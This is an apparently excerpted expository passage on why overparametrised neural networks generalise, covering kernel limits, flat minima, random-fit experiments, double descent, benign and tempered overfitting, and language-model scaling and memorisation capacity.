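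The drawback of this simplification is that the kernel stays fixed at its random starting value. In image networks used in practice, the hidden units come to respond to useful features of the pictures during training, which is part of why the networks perform well. In the infinitely wide limit, with this scaling, the hidden units hardly change and learn no features. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the kernel of a network during training. The change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size and settled at 2.4 times, so a theory with a fixed kernel cannot describe such a network.

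### What researchers know about deep networks

Results on networks that do learn features mostly cover particular combinations of architecture and loss. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) list work in which gradient methods tend to find parameters with a small norm, low-rank matrices, large margins or flat regions of the loss. They also ask whether such work overstates the importance of the details of particular optimisers, since networks generalise well under many different ones.

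Litman and Guo aim for a general theory in which the kernel may change. They assume that the network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters and that the loss is a convex function of the outputs. Strictly, the smoothness condition excludes networks built from ReLU, the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, because ReLU has a kink.

Litman and Guo's theory divides the possible changes in the training predictions into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it could not. Suppose the input (1, 2) occurs twice in the training data, once with the answer 5 and once with 7. Gradient descent moves both predictions to 6 and leaves errors of +1 and −1. The disagreement between the two answers lies in the reservoir. Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir do not affect any prediction for new data, because training can affect new predictions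 only by changing the parameters, and these errors never changed them.

This makes sense of noise that training leaves unfitted. But a network that has fitted every label exactly, noise included, has no error left to keep in the reservoir. For noise in the signal channel, Litman and Guo rely on the random choice of batches. Over a training time T, a real pattern pushes the test predictions in a consistent direction, by an amount proportional to T. They bound the effect of noise by a term of order

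T/√n + √(η·T/b)

where n is the number of examples, η the learning rate and b the batch size. For large n and long training this is much smaller than T. The proof requires that swapping two training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by no more than order 1/n. That is a strong requirement, because a run in which individual examples make so little difference has little opportunity to memorise them.

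For squared loss, they also prove that the change in the test predictions is an exact linear function of the change in the training predictions, even for a network that is far from linear. This function depends on the whole course of training. The theorem describes how training changes predictions on new inputs, but does not guarantee that those predictions are right.

The theory also led to a practical rule that an optimiser should update a parameter only if the square of its average slope over the batch exceeds the variance of the slopes divided by b − 1. With b = 101 examples in a batch, the average must be more than a tenth of the standard deviation. Litman and Guo tested the rule on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise (known as grokking). A small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reached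 95% accuracy on held-out cases after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 steps for AdamW (Adam with weight decay). The AdamW run also shows that ordinary training can stay at a memorising solution for thousands of steps, so any implicit bias towards solutions that generalise can take a long time to show.

### Flat minima

A more geometric proposal is that training tends to end in flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. One argument for better generalisation is that a solution whose loss stays low when its parameters change slightly doesn't depend on fine details of the training set. Training might end in flat minima because the noise from small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp ones.

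Some measurements fit this picture. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026), a small single-author study, reports that training with large batches led to minima 11.8 times as sharp as training with small batches, and to a test error 1.61 percentage points higher. This is a correlation between sharpness and test error, and batch size may affect test error in other ways. Batch noise also isn't essential. Pakman and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which gradient descent without random batches, but with explicit regularisation, did about as well.

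In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in a ReLU network can change the sharpness without changing the function. For example, a single unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, trained to output 1 on the input 1, has the loss (a·w − 1)². The settings a = 1, w = 1 and a = 0.1, w = 10 give the same function. Raising a by 0.1 changes the first network's prediction to 1.1 and its loss to 0.01, but it changes the second network's prediction to 2 and its loss to 1. Measured by the largest curvature of the loss, the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

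So sharpness in the raw parameters cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises. It may still be informative about networks trained by the same procedure. In this example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − w² constant, so a run that starts near zero ends near the balanced solution and never reaches the sharp copy.

Sharp minima can also generalise well when they represent different functions from flat minima. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on a data set plus additional correctly labelled examples, and examined the solutions in the loss landscape of the original data alone. The solutions generalised well but occupied little volume in that landscape, which would explain why training on the smaller data set doesn't find them. On this account, training is more likely to find a kind of solution that takes up more of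 the parameter space.

### Guessing parameters at random

The volume hypothesis holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a far larger volume than those that don't. If so, gradient descent doesn't have to be biased towards good solutions, because almost any method that fits the data would probably find one.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method called guess-and-check. They drew every parameter of a network at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network fitted the training data. The network was a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters. It had to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits or of CIFAR-10 photographs after training on 2 to 32 images. Chiang and colleagues point out that a network this size can fit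 all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guessing had a test accuracy similar to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, which uses random batches.

Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights in each layer so that larger weights could not lower the loss artificially. Without matching networks by loss, SGD did much better than random fitting, because most of the random fits had a higher loss. Within each method, lower loss was associated with better test accuracy even when every training image was already classified correctly. Part of gradient descent's advantage is therefore that it reaches low losses, which the experiment deliberately excludes.

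The tiny data sets are unavoidable. Peleg and Hein (2024) note in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that a random function gets n two-class labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ. For 32 labels, that is about one in 4.3 billion. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it is one in 10^50,000. Random networks may hit on a simple rule more often than random functions do, but waiting for one to fit a full data set would still take too long. For somewhat larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used search methods that start from the best network so far and try random changes. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's, though they acknowledge that such searches don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

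Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In their experiments, networks found by guess-and-check generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, and widening the network helped SGD but not guess-and-check.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, because other researchers had found support for the volume hypothesis in larger data sets. They used the Wang–Landau method, an algorithm from statistical physics, so that they didn't have to wait for random guesses to succeed. The algorithm moves through the parameter space by flipping the signs of a few weights at a time, and it is more likely to accept a move to a combination of training and test accuracy that it has estimated to be rare.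 They could then work out from the record of moves how many networks had each combination. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used at most 600 training images. Even so, some runs took more than three weeks.

The table gives the test accuracy of a typical random fit and gradient descent for the basic network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

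| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the number of MNIST images rose from 30 to 600, gradient descent's lead over random fits shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments show that a typical random fit is far better than chance, which is remarkable for a network with 76,000 weights fitted to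 600 images, but they don't yet show that gradient descent's advantage disappears.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the true rule behind the data, so no solution has a large volume just because it generalises. They think the underlying fact is that random parameters tend to produce simple functions, which generalise well when the true rule is also simple.

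### Why width and depth have different effects

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible only if the matrix has some structure, which here is low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second begins with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6.

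The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices. In the basic version, the product is a neural network without the nonlinear function between layers. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. Guess-and-check repeatedly draws all the matrices at random until their product agrees with the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows. In the limit, a random fit is no more likely to be right about the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignored the data. This is because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so knowing the 1, the 2 and the 3 gives no information about the fourth entry. The proof covers linear networks and nonlinear ones whose activation function changes sign when its input does. However, gradient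 descent from a small random start provably recovers the matrix for two-layer linear networks, under a condition on the measurements. Good generalisation in this case therefore requires gradient descent, or at least something other than random sampling.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random square matrices is nearly of rank one, because one direction comes to dominate. If the true matrix has rank one, a random fit from a deep network is therefore likely to put a value close to 6 in the empty place. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor reconstruction falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth. The theorem assumes a linear network, suitable measurements and rescaled random matrices. It also assumes that the true matrix has exactly the structure that deep products tend to have, so it is not evidence that depth helps with other kinds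 of rule.

In their experiments, they reconstructed 5-by-5 matrices of rank one from 15 measurements. Guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict. They could not include ReLU networks because these needed too many draws to fit the data.

Madhow and Wang do cover ReLU networks, and they reach a more favourable result for random fits. They suppose that a small network, with width w and depth d, could explain the data, and they draw the parameters of a much larger one, with width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit. They prove that the share of wrong predictions on new data is then at most of order

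w·d·W·D/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a rule that a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep can express, the product is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million parameters. The bound therefore starts to be informative at a much smaller number of examples than the parameter count would suggest.

The proof relies on counting copies of the small network inside the large one. If 10 of the 1,000 units in each layer compute what the small network computes, large negative offsets can switch off the other 990 by making ReLU output zero. The weights leading out of those 990 units then have no effect and can take any value. They make up 99% of the weights between two layers, so an enormous volume of settings produces the simple rule. A complicated rule that needs most of the units leaves few weights free.

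The two theoretical results are compatible, because the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues excludes ReLU and the bound of Madhow and Wang also weakens as the network gets wider. Madhow and Wang admit that nobody could carry out their sampling rule in practice. They chose it to separate the architecture's effect from the optimiser's. Their bound also weakens quickly when labels are wrong. If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted and the network must fit every label, the bound on the error is of order W·ε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

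## Double descent and harmless fitting of noise

Most large data sets contain some wrong labels, and a network trained for long enough will fit those along with the right ones. How much this harms its predictions on new data depends on the model's size relative to the data. As model size increases, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model is only just large enough to fit everything, and then usually falls again, sometimes below the best result of any smaller model. This pattern is called double descent.

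Researchers had noticed such peaks in particular models since 1989, but Belkin and colleagues coined the term "double descent" and argued that the pattern is general. Their clearest experiment used a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training fits only the outgoing weights, so this is linear regression on N random features of each image. When N exceeded the number of training examples, the researchers chose the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent from zero would also reach.

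The model was trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. As the number of features N grew, the test error followed the classical U-shape and rose to a peak at N = 10,000, the smallest size that fits the training set exactly. At that size the model could not classify digits at all. With more features the error fell below the lowest point of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

A network with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts every weight, behaved similarly on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, which the network reached with only 50 hidden units.

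### Why the error peaks at the threshold

A model with one parameter can show the cause. Suppose the model is w·x and the right answer is always 0, so the best w is 0. One training example has the input 0.1 and, because of noise, the answer 1. A second has the input 1 and the correct answer 0. One parameter cannot fit both, and least squares gives w = 0.099, so the noise does little harm.

Without the second example, the model can fit its data exactly, but only with w = 10. It then predicts 10 instead of 0 for the input 1. The noise is no larger than before, but the model has to fit it using an input close to zero.

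If the model has a second feature and the noisy example's input becomes (0.1, 1), many settings fit that example, and the minimum-norm one is (0.099, 0.99). It predicts 0.099 on the input (1, 0) and 0.99 on (0, 1), so neither prediction is nearly as bad as 10.

The same thing happens with thousands of parameters. A model with as many parameters as training examples usually has only one exact fit. Some combinations of features vary little in the sample, and this fit needs large weights on them to reproduce the noise. The curve passes through every training point but swings widely between them. With more parameters, the model has many exact fits, and a method that favours small weights can find one that swings less.

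Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the parameters was largest at the threshold and fell steadily beyond it. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, a fit with 40 random features had a norm of about 695, while a fit with 4,000 had a norm of about 159 and was visibly smoother.

In 2018 the physicist Stefano Spigler and colleagues compared the threshold to jamming, a phase transition in which loose particles lock into place once they are packed tightly enough.

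### Deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in networks closer to those used in practice. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at different layer widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with wrong labels on 15% of the training images. The test error peaked at about the width where the training error reached zero, then fell again as the width increased towards the standard size.

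Label noise made the peak much stronger. With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 test error only levelled off near the threshold. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the test error peaked even without added noise, as did the test loss of transformers trained to translate between languages. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that random noise is not essential to the peak, because wrong labels that followed a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect.

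To test whether the peak comes from sensitivity to noise, they also trained five networks with independently drawn label noise and combined their predictions by voting. Voting should cancel many of the errors near the threshold if those errors differ from one network to another, and it did help most there.

The peak moved towards larger networks whenever more label noise, more training images or data augmentation made the data harder to fit, so a parameter count alone can't locate it. Nakkiran and colleagues instead used what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure brings the average training error close to zero. In practice they allowed an error of 10%. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the true labels and on how long training lasts.

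They hypothesise that any change that raises the effective complexity should reduce the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of examples n, but may reduce or increase it when the complexity is close to n. They admit that they have no formal definition of "well below" or "well above", and no way to predict how wide the critical region around n is. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a rise in the error could always mean that the region is wider than expected. The hypothesis led them to look for double descent along two other axes, and they found it.

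### Longer training

Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a single large network can pass through the threshold during one run. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell at first, rose as the network came close to fitting the wrong labels, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped test-error curve and did best when training stopped early. The test error of a small network fell throughout training.

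In some runs the final error was lower than the first minimum. A developer who stopped training when the test error first rose would miss this second improvement. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent over training time only in runs with added label noise, even though some experiments with clean labels showed a peak in test error as model size increased.

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) examined how much label noise is needed for the effect to appear. The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% random labels and ten random seeds for each setting. Networks of half the standard width showed little or no double descent at any noise level. Networks of standard width and above showed it strongly when more than 2.5% of the labels were noisy.

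The effect also depended on the fine detail of the images. With 20% label noise, it disappeared when the researchers kept only the 100 or fewer principal components along which the images vary most. A linear model in the same work predicts that the effect also disappears in very large networks, but the experiments don't show how large a ResNet18 would have to be.

### When more data makes a model worse

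The toy example also shows that extra data can make a model worse. The model with two features and the single noisy example (0.1, 1) had the parameters (0.099, 0.99). Suppose we add a second example with the input (0, 1) and the correct answer 0, so that the model has as many examples as parameters. Fitting the new example forces w2 to be 0, so w1 has to be 10 to fit the first. The best parameters are both zero, so the squared length of the parameters measures their error, and adding a correct example has increased it from about 1 to 100.

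Nakkiran and colleagues found that, at some model sizes, a transformer trained to translate German into English had a higher test loss with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. The larger training set improved results at most sizes, but it also moved the peak in test loss towards larger models, some of which had been well past the peak with 4,000 pairs. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled, so over a range of sizes four times as many images brought no improvement.

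These models were trained to completion. When training instead stopped at the best point, the 18,000 sentences always gave a better result than the 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues hadn't seen extra data worsen results in any setting with optimal stopping, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful about training models to completion near the threshold, but only a weak reason to collect less data.

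### A formula for the error

For linear regression, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve. In their simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance s². The squared true weights add up to r², the strength of the signal. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. As both numbers grow, the expected squared difference between the minimum-norm prediction and the noise-free answer approaches

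s²·g/(1 − g) for g below 1

r²·(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

Below the threshold, all of the error comes from noise, but above it the model also loses part of the signal. The n training inputs span only n of the p directions in parameter space, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in the others. When the features are equally scaled, on average a fraction n/p = 1/g of the true weights' squared length r² lies inside the span, and the rest, r²·(1 − 1/g), is lost. The noise term shrinks as g grows because the fit spreads the noise over more parameters.

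The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.25. The last column gives the error with a well-chosen penalty on large weights.

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total error | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

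Predicting 0 every time would give an error of 1, and near the threshold the fitted model does worse than that. The error descends a second time beyond the threshold, but its lowest value there is 0.75, at g = 2, which is three times the error at g = 0.5, so size alone never beats the small model. As g grows further, the error rises again towards 1 because the fit loses nearly all of the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, attributes double descent mainly to the variance and warns more generally that it doesn't mean larger models always generalise better.

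The formula also shows how the error changes as data is added. With 1,100 parameters, the error is 0.75 for 550 examples, 2.59 for 1,000 and 0.25 for 2,200.

### Where the benefit of size comes from

The small model does best in the table because it already contains every relevant feature, so extra parameters don't help. Real models rarely contain them all, so Hastie and colleagues studied a variant in which some relevant features are missing and a larger model includes more of them. If the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), with r² and s² as before, the error is 1.58 at g = 0.5 and has its minimum of 0.94 at about six parameters per example. The best model is now overparametrised, although it barely improves on always predicting 0.

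The benefit is larger in another variant, where a few hidden quantities determine the answer and every feature is a noisy measurement of them, like readings from many imprecise thermometers in one room. Each new thermometer adds information about the same temperature, and the measurement errors average out. In simulations with 20 hidden quantities, the model's error fell steadily beyond the threshold, and in theory it is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features per example.

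So the benefit of size comes from structure in the data. In the thermometer case, the directions in which the features vary most also determine the answer, and minimum-norm regression fits those directions most easily. Belkin and colleagues make a similar assumption about real data when they attribute the second descent to smoothness. A larger model can contain a smoother exact fit, but this helps only if the true function is smooth.

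### What regularisation does to the peak

An obvious objection is that nobody has to train a model in this way. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the average loss, which for a linear model has the same effect as weight decay. With equally scaled features the best λ is s²·g/r², and the error is then s²·g·m, where m is the positive solution of

λ·g·m² + (1 − g + λ)·m = 1

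This gives the last column of the table. At g = 1.1 the best penalty reduces the error from 2.59 to 0.43, and the peak disappears. Hastie and colleagues prove that a developer can use cross-validation, which tests several penalties on held-out examples, to find a penalty that is as good in the limit.

Much the same holds for deep networks. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, the peak appears in training without early stopping or regularisation. The exception was ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak as model size increased, even when they stopped each run at its best point. Regularisation may also be why double descent attracted little attention for so long. Belkin and colleagues point out that statisticians who used very flexible models almost always smoothed or penalised them, which hides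 the peak.

The penalty has to be well chosen, though. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a network of fixed size, test error changed much as it does with model size. Weaker weight decay raises the effective complexity, so the wrong setting can put even a large network near its threshold.

The objection shows that the peak can be avoided, but it doesn't explain away the success of large models. In the thermometer case, the best penalty for a heavily overparametrised model shrinks to zero, so the exact fit is also the best one.

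### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth and colleagues object that, in plots of double descent for trees, boosting and linear regression, the horizontal axis mixes two ways of adding parameters. Each way by itself gives an ordinary curve, and the second descent begins where the experimenters switch from one to the other.

The case is clearest for decision trees. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves, the end points at which a tree makes its predictions. Once the tree fitted all 10,000 training digits, it could not grow further, so they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off as the number of leaves increased. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only reduced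 the error. They could move the peak in the error, or remove it, by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same pattern in the boosting experiment, which first added rounds of correction and then averaged separate models.

Linear regression has two quantities that can be varied separately, although it seems to have only one. The minimum-norm solution with p features and n examples is equivalent to first building n combined features from the p original ones, using only the inputs, and then fitting n weights to them. Once p exceeds n, extra features only improve the combinations. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of original features and the number of combined features separately, they could move the peak in test error away from p = n and produce curves with several peaks.

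They then measured complexity by the effective number of parameters a model uses when it predicts on new inputs. This number doesn't keep growing past the threshold, and when they plotted the error against it, the double descent curves became roughly U-shaped, as in the classical picture.

This seems decisive for trees and boosting, since a single tree and an average of trees are different methods. For regression the disagreement is more about description, because the test error of an unregularised regression still peaks at p = n as features are added, whatever the axis is called. The re-analysis also explains why the peak disappears under a better measure of complexity, which fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that parameter count doesn't determine where the peak occurs. Curth and colleagues limit their claims to methods other than deep learning, and training ResNets at different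 widths involves no obvious switch of method at the interpolation threshold.

### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

A model beyond the threshold fits all the noise in its training data, so its good predictions need an explanation. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when minimum-norm regression can fit noisy answers exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They call this benign overfitting.

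The condition concerns how the variance of the inputs is distributed. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and sort them by variance from largest to smallest. (With correlated features, the principal components play this role.) After setting aside the k largest, two "effective ranks" describe the rest:

r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

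Both ranks roughly count the directions over which the remaining variance is spread. They equal m if there are m remaining features of equal scale, and are close to 1 if one feature dominates.

The theorem takes the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The error due to noise is then, up to constant factors, the noise variance multiplied by

k/n + n/R_k

Suppose a dataset has n = 100 examples, five features with variance 1 and 10,000 features with variance 0.001. If k, the number of features set aside, is less than 5, at least one feature with variance 1 remains, so the effective rank r_k is at most 15, which is too small compared with n. With k = 5, the remaining variances add up to 10, and both effective ranks are 10,000. The noise term is then 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so, up to constant factors, about 6% of the noise variance reaches the predictions.

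Following a single error shows where the 0.01 comes from. The small features of any one example have a total squared length of about 10,000·0.001 = 10. To absorb an error of 1 in that example's answer, the fit can add a tenth of each small feature's value to that feature's weight, which changes the prediction for that example by 1. The small features of a new example are unrelated to the old ones, so their inner product is typically about 0.1, and the new prediction changes by about 0.01. A hundred such errors, with random signs, add up to about 0.1, and the square of that is 0.01. With 1,000 small features of variance 0.01, the total variance would be the same, but this squared change would be ten times as large.

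The remaining 0.05 is the usual error from estimating five weights from 100 noisy examples. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains that benign overfitting needs k to be small compared with n, and R_k to be large compared with n so that the error from fitting noise spreads evenly over many directions.

Keeping the error from noise small isn't enough for good predictions, because the model must also recover the signal. The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues has a second term of order √(r_0/n), multiplied by the squared length of the true weights and the largest variance. In the example r_0 is 15, so √(r_0/n) is about 0.39, and the theorem does not guarantee a small total error. If the signal lies entirely in the five large features, the actual loss is much smaller than the bound. The small features then act like a ridge penalty of strength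 10 against 100 examples. They shrink the five weights by about 10/110, or 9%, so the resulting squared error is less than 1% of the signal's variance.

Benign overfitting requires overparametrisation, since there must be many more unimportant directions than examples, but overparametrisation isn't enough. With equally scaled features, as in the table, a large g makes the noise harmless but also destroys the signal. Bartlett and colleagues found that the condition for benign overfitting is very restrictive when the list of variances is infinite and fixed. For example, overfitting isn't benign if the kth variance is 1/k^1.1. Many more patterns of variances qualify when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

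### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Adding more images of the same kind to a data set doesn't increase the number of input dimensions. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) therefore kept the task fixed and studied how the error changes as the number of examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing (or, for numerical answers, grows without limit). It is tempered if the error settles between these two extremes.

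The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, is a familiar example of tempered overfitting. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the rule copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, and more data doesn't change this. If the rule instead takes a vote among several neighbours, and their number grows slowly with n, its error approaches the best possible, but it no longer fits every training label. Overfitting is catastrophic in regression at the double descent peak.

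For kernel regression, the linear theory behind very wide networks, Mallinar and colleagues worked out which case applies. If the kth variance falls like 1/k^α with α above 1, the extra error approaches (α − 1)·s², where s² is the noise variance. For very wide ReLU networks on d-dimensional data, α is (d + 1)/d, so the extra error is about s²/d. With ten dimensions, fitting the noise adds a tenth of its variance to the error. When the variances fall much faster, as they do with the popular Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely.

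They then trained a wide ResNet to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. They flipped different shares of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted all of them, including the flipped ones. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the error levelled off above the best possible value. In these classification tasks it came close to the share of flipped labels, much as with the nearest-neighbour rule. Even when the right answer was the same for every input, a small network that fitted slightly noisy labels did not learn to always give that answer.

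The networks in these experiments overfit in the tempered way when training continues to an exact fit. Stopping early made the overfitting nearly benign. ResNets trained on photographs of house numbers approached zero test error as the data grew if training stopped at the best moment, even though many labels were wrong. In a regression task with one small network, the test error came close to its minimum early on, then rose as the network fitted the noise, and did not fall again. Nakkiran and colleagues did see a second descent during training in large ResNets, but developers cannot count on one.

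All this evidence comes from data sets of moderate size, as Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge, but it agrees with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on partly random labels. "Benign" is therefore too generous a word for the overfitting of standard image networks that have memorised wrong labels, although these networks still predict far better than chance.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the three cases in terms of information. A model that fits n noisy labels exactly has to store all of their randomness. For 50,000 images in two classes with 10% of the labels flipped at random, that is about 0.47 bits per label, or 23,000 bits in total. The amount is the same whether the overfitting is benign or tempered. In the benign case none of the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs, while in the tempered case a fixed fraction of it does. A developer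 therefore can't identify the kind of overfitting by measuring how much a network has memorised, but can do so by testing it on new examples with carefully checked labels.

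## Language models with more parameters than training tokens

The image networks in the previous sections had many parameters for every training example and were trained repeatedly on the same examples. Most large language models instead have far more training tokens than parameters, so by the usual count they are not overparametrised. That could change, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text.

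### Tokens per parameter

To decide how large a language model to train, and on how much text, developers often use the Chinchilla law from 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains E as the part of language that nobody could predict, the second term as the loss added by using too small a model, and the third as the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter.

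Many developers train on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the upper end of current practice at 2,000 tokens per parameter. One model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, compared with the 160 billion tokens recommended by the Chinchilla rule.

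The Chinchilla law also assumes that every token is new to the model. In a single pass over fresh text, the model predicts each batch before training on it, so each batch is a small in-distribution test and the training loss stays close to the risk. The model can lower this loss only by learning something that carries over to unseen text. From the second pass on, it can also lower the loss by recalling what it has already read. After many passes over a small collection, the training loss is no longer a guide to the risk.

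Having more training tokens than parameters doesn't guarantee that the data determine a model's behaviour, as the two-parameter epidemic model showed. Fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples, so it can make a large model overparametrised again.

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. At 20 tokens per parameter, developers with four times the computing power would train a model twice as large on twice as much text. After five years at these rates, they would need 32 times as much text, but the web would contain only 1.16 times as much.

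### How much a model can memorise

Parameters and tokens are different units, so comparing their counts is a crude test of whether a model could memorise its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured both the models' capacity and the data in bits. They trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits. As with random labels, a model can get these tokens right only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is therefore how many fewer bits it takes to describe the training strings with the trained model than without it.

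As the number of strings grew, the amount of information each model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. They also depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which another family of transformers, trained on random labels, stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

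When the data exceed a model's capacity, the model has to spread a fixed number of bits over more examples, so it stores less about each one. With real text, a model can also learn general patterns, so Morris and colleagues counted as memorisation only the information a model stored about a training passage beyond what a reference model, trained on much more text, could predict. Test loss rose as the size of the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. This is double descent again, with the threshold measured in bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for individual examples has to save space by storing what the examples have in common. The curves fit this explanation but don't prove it.

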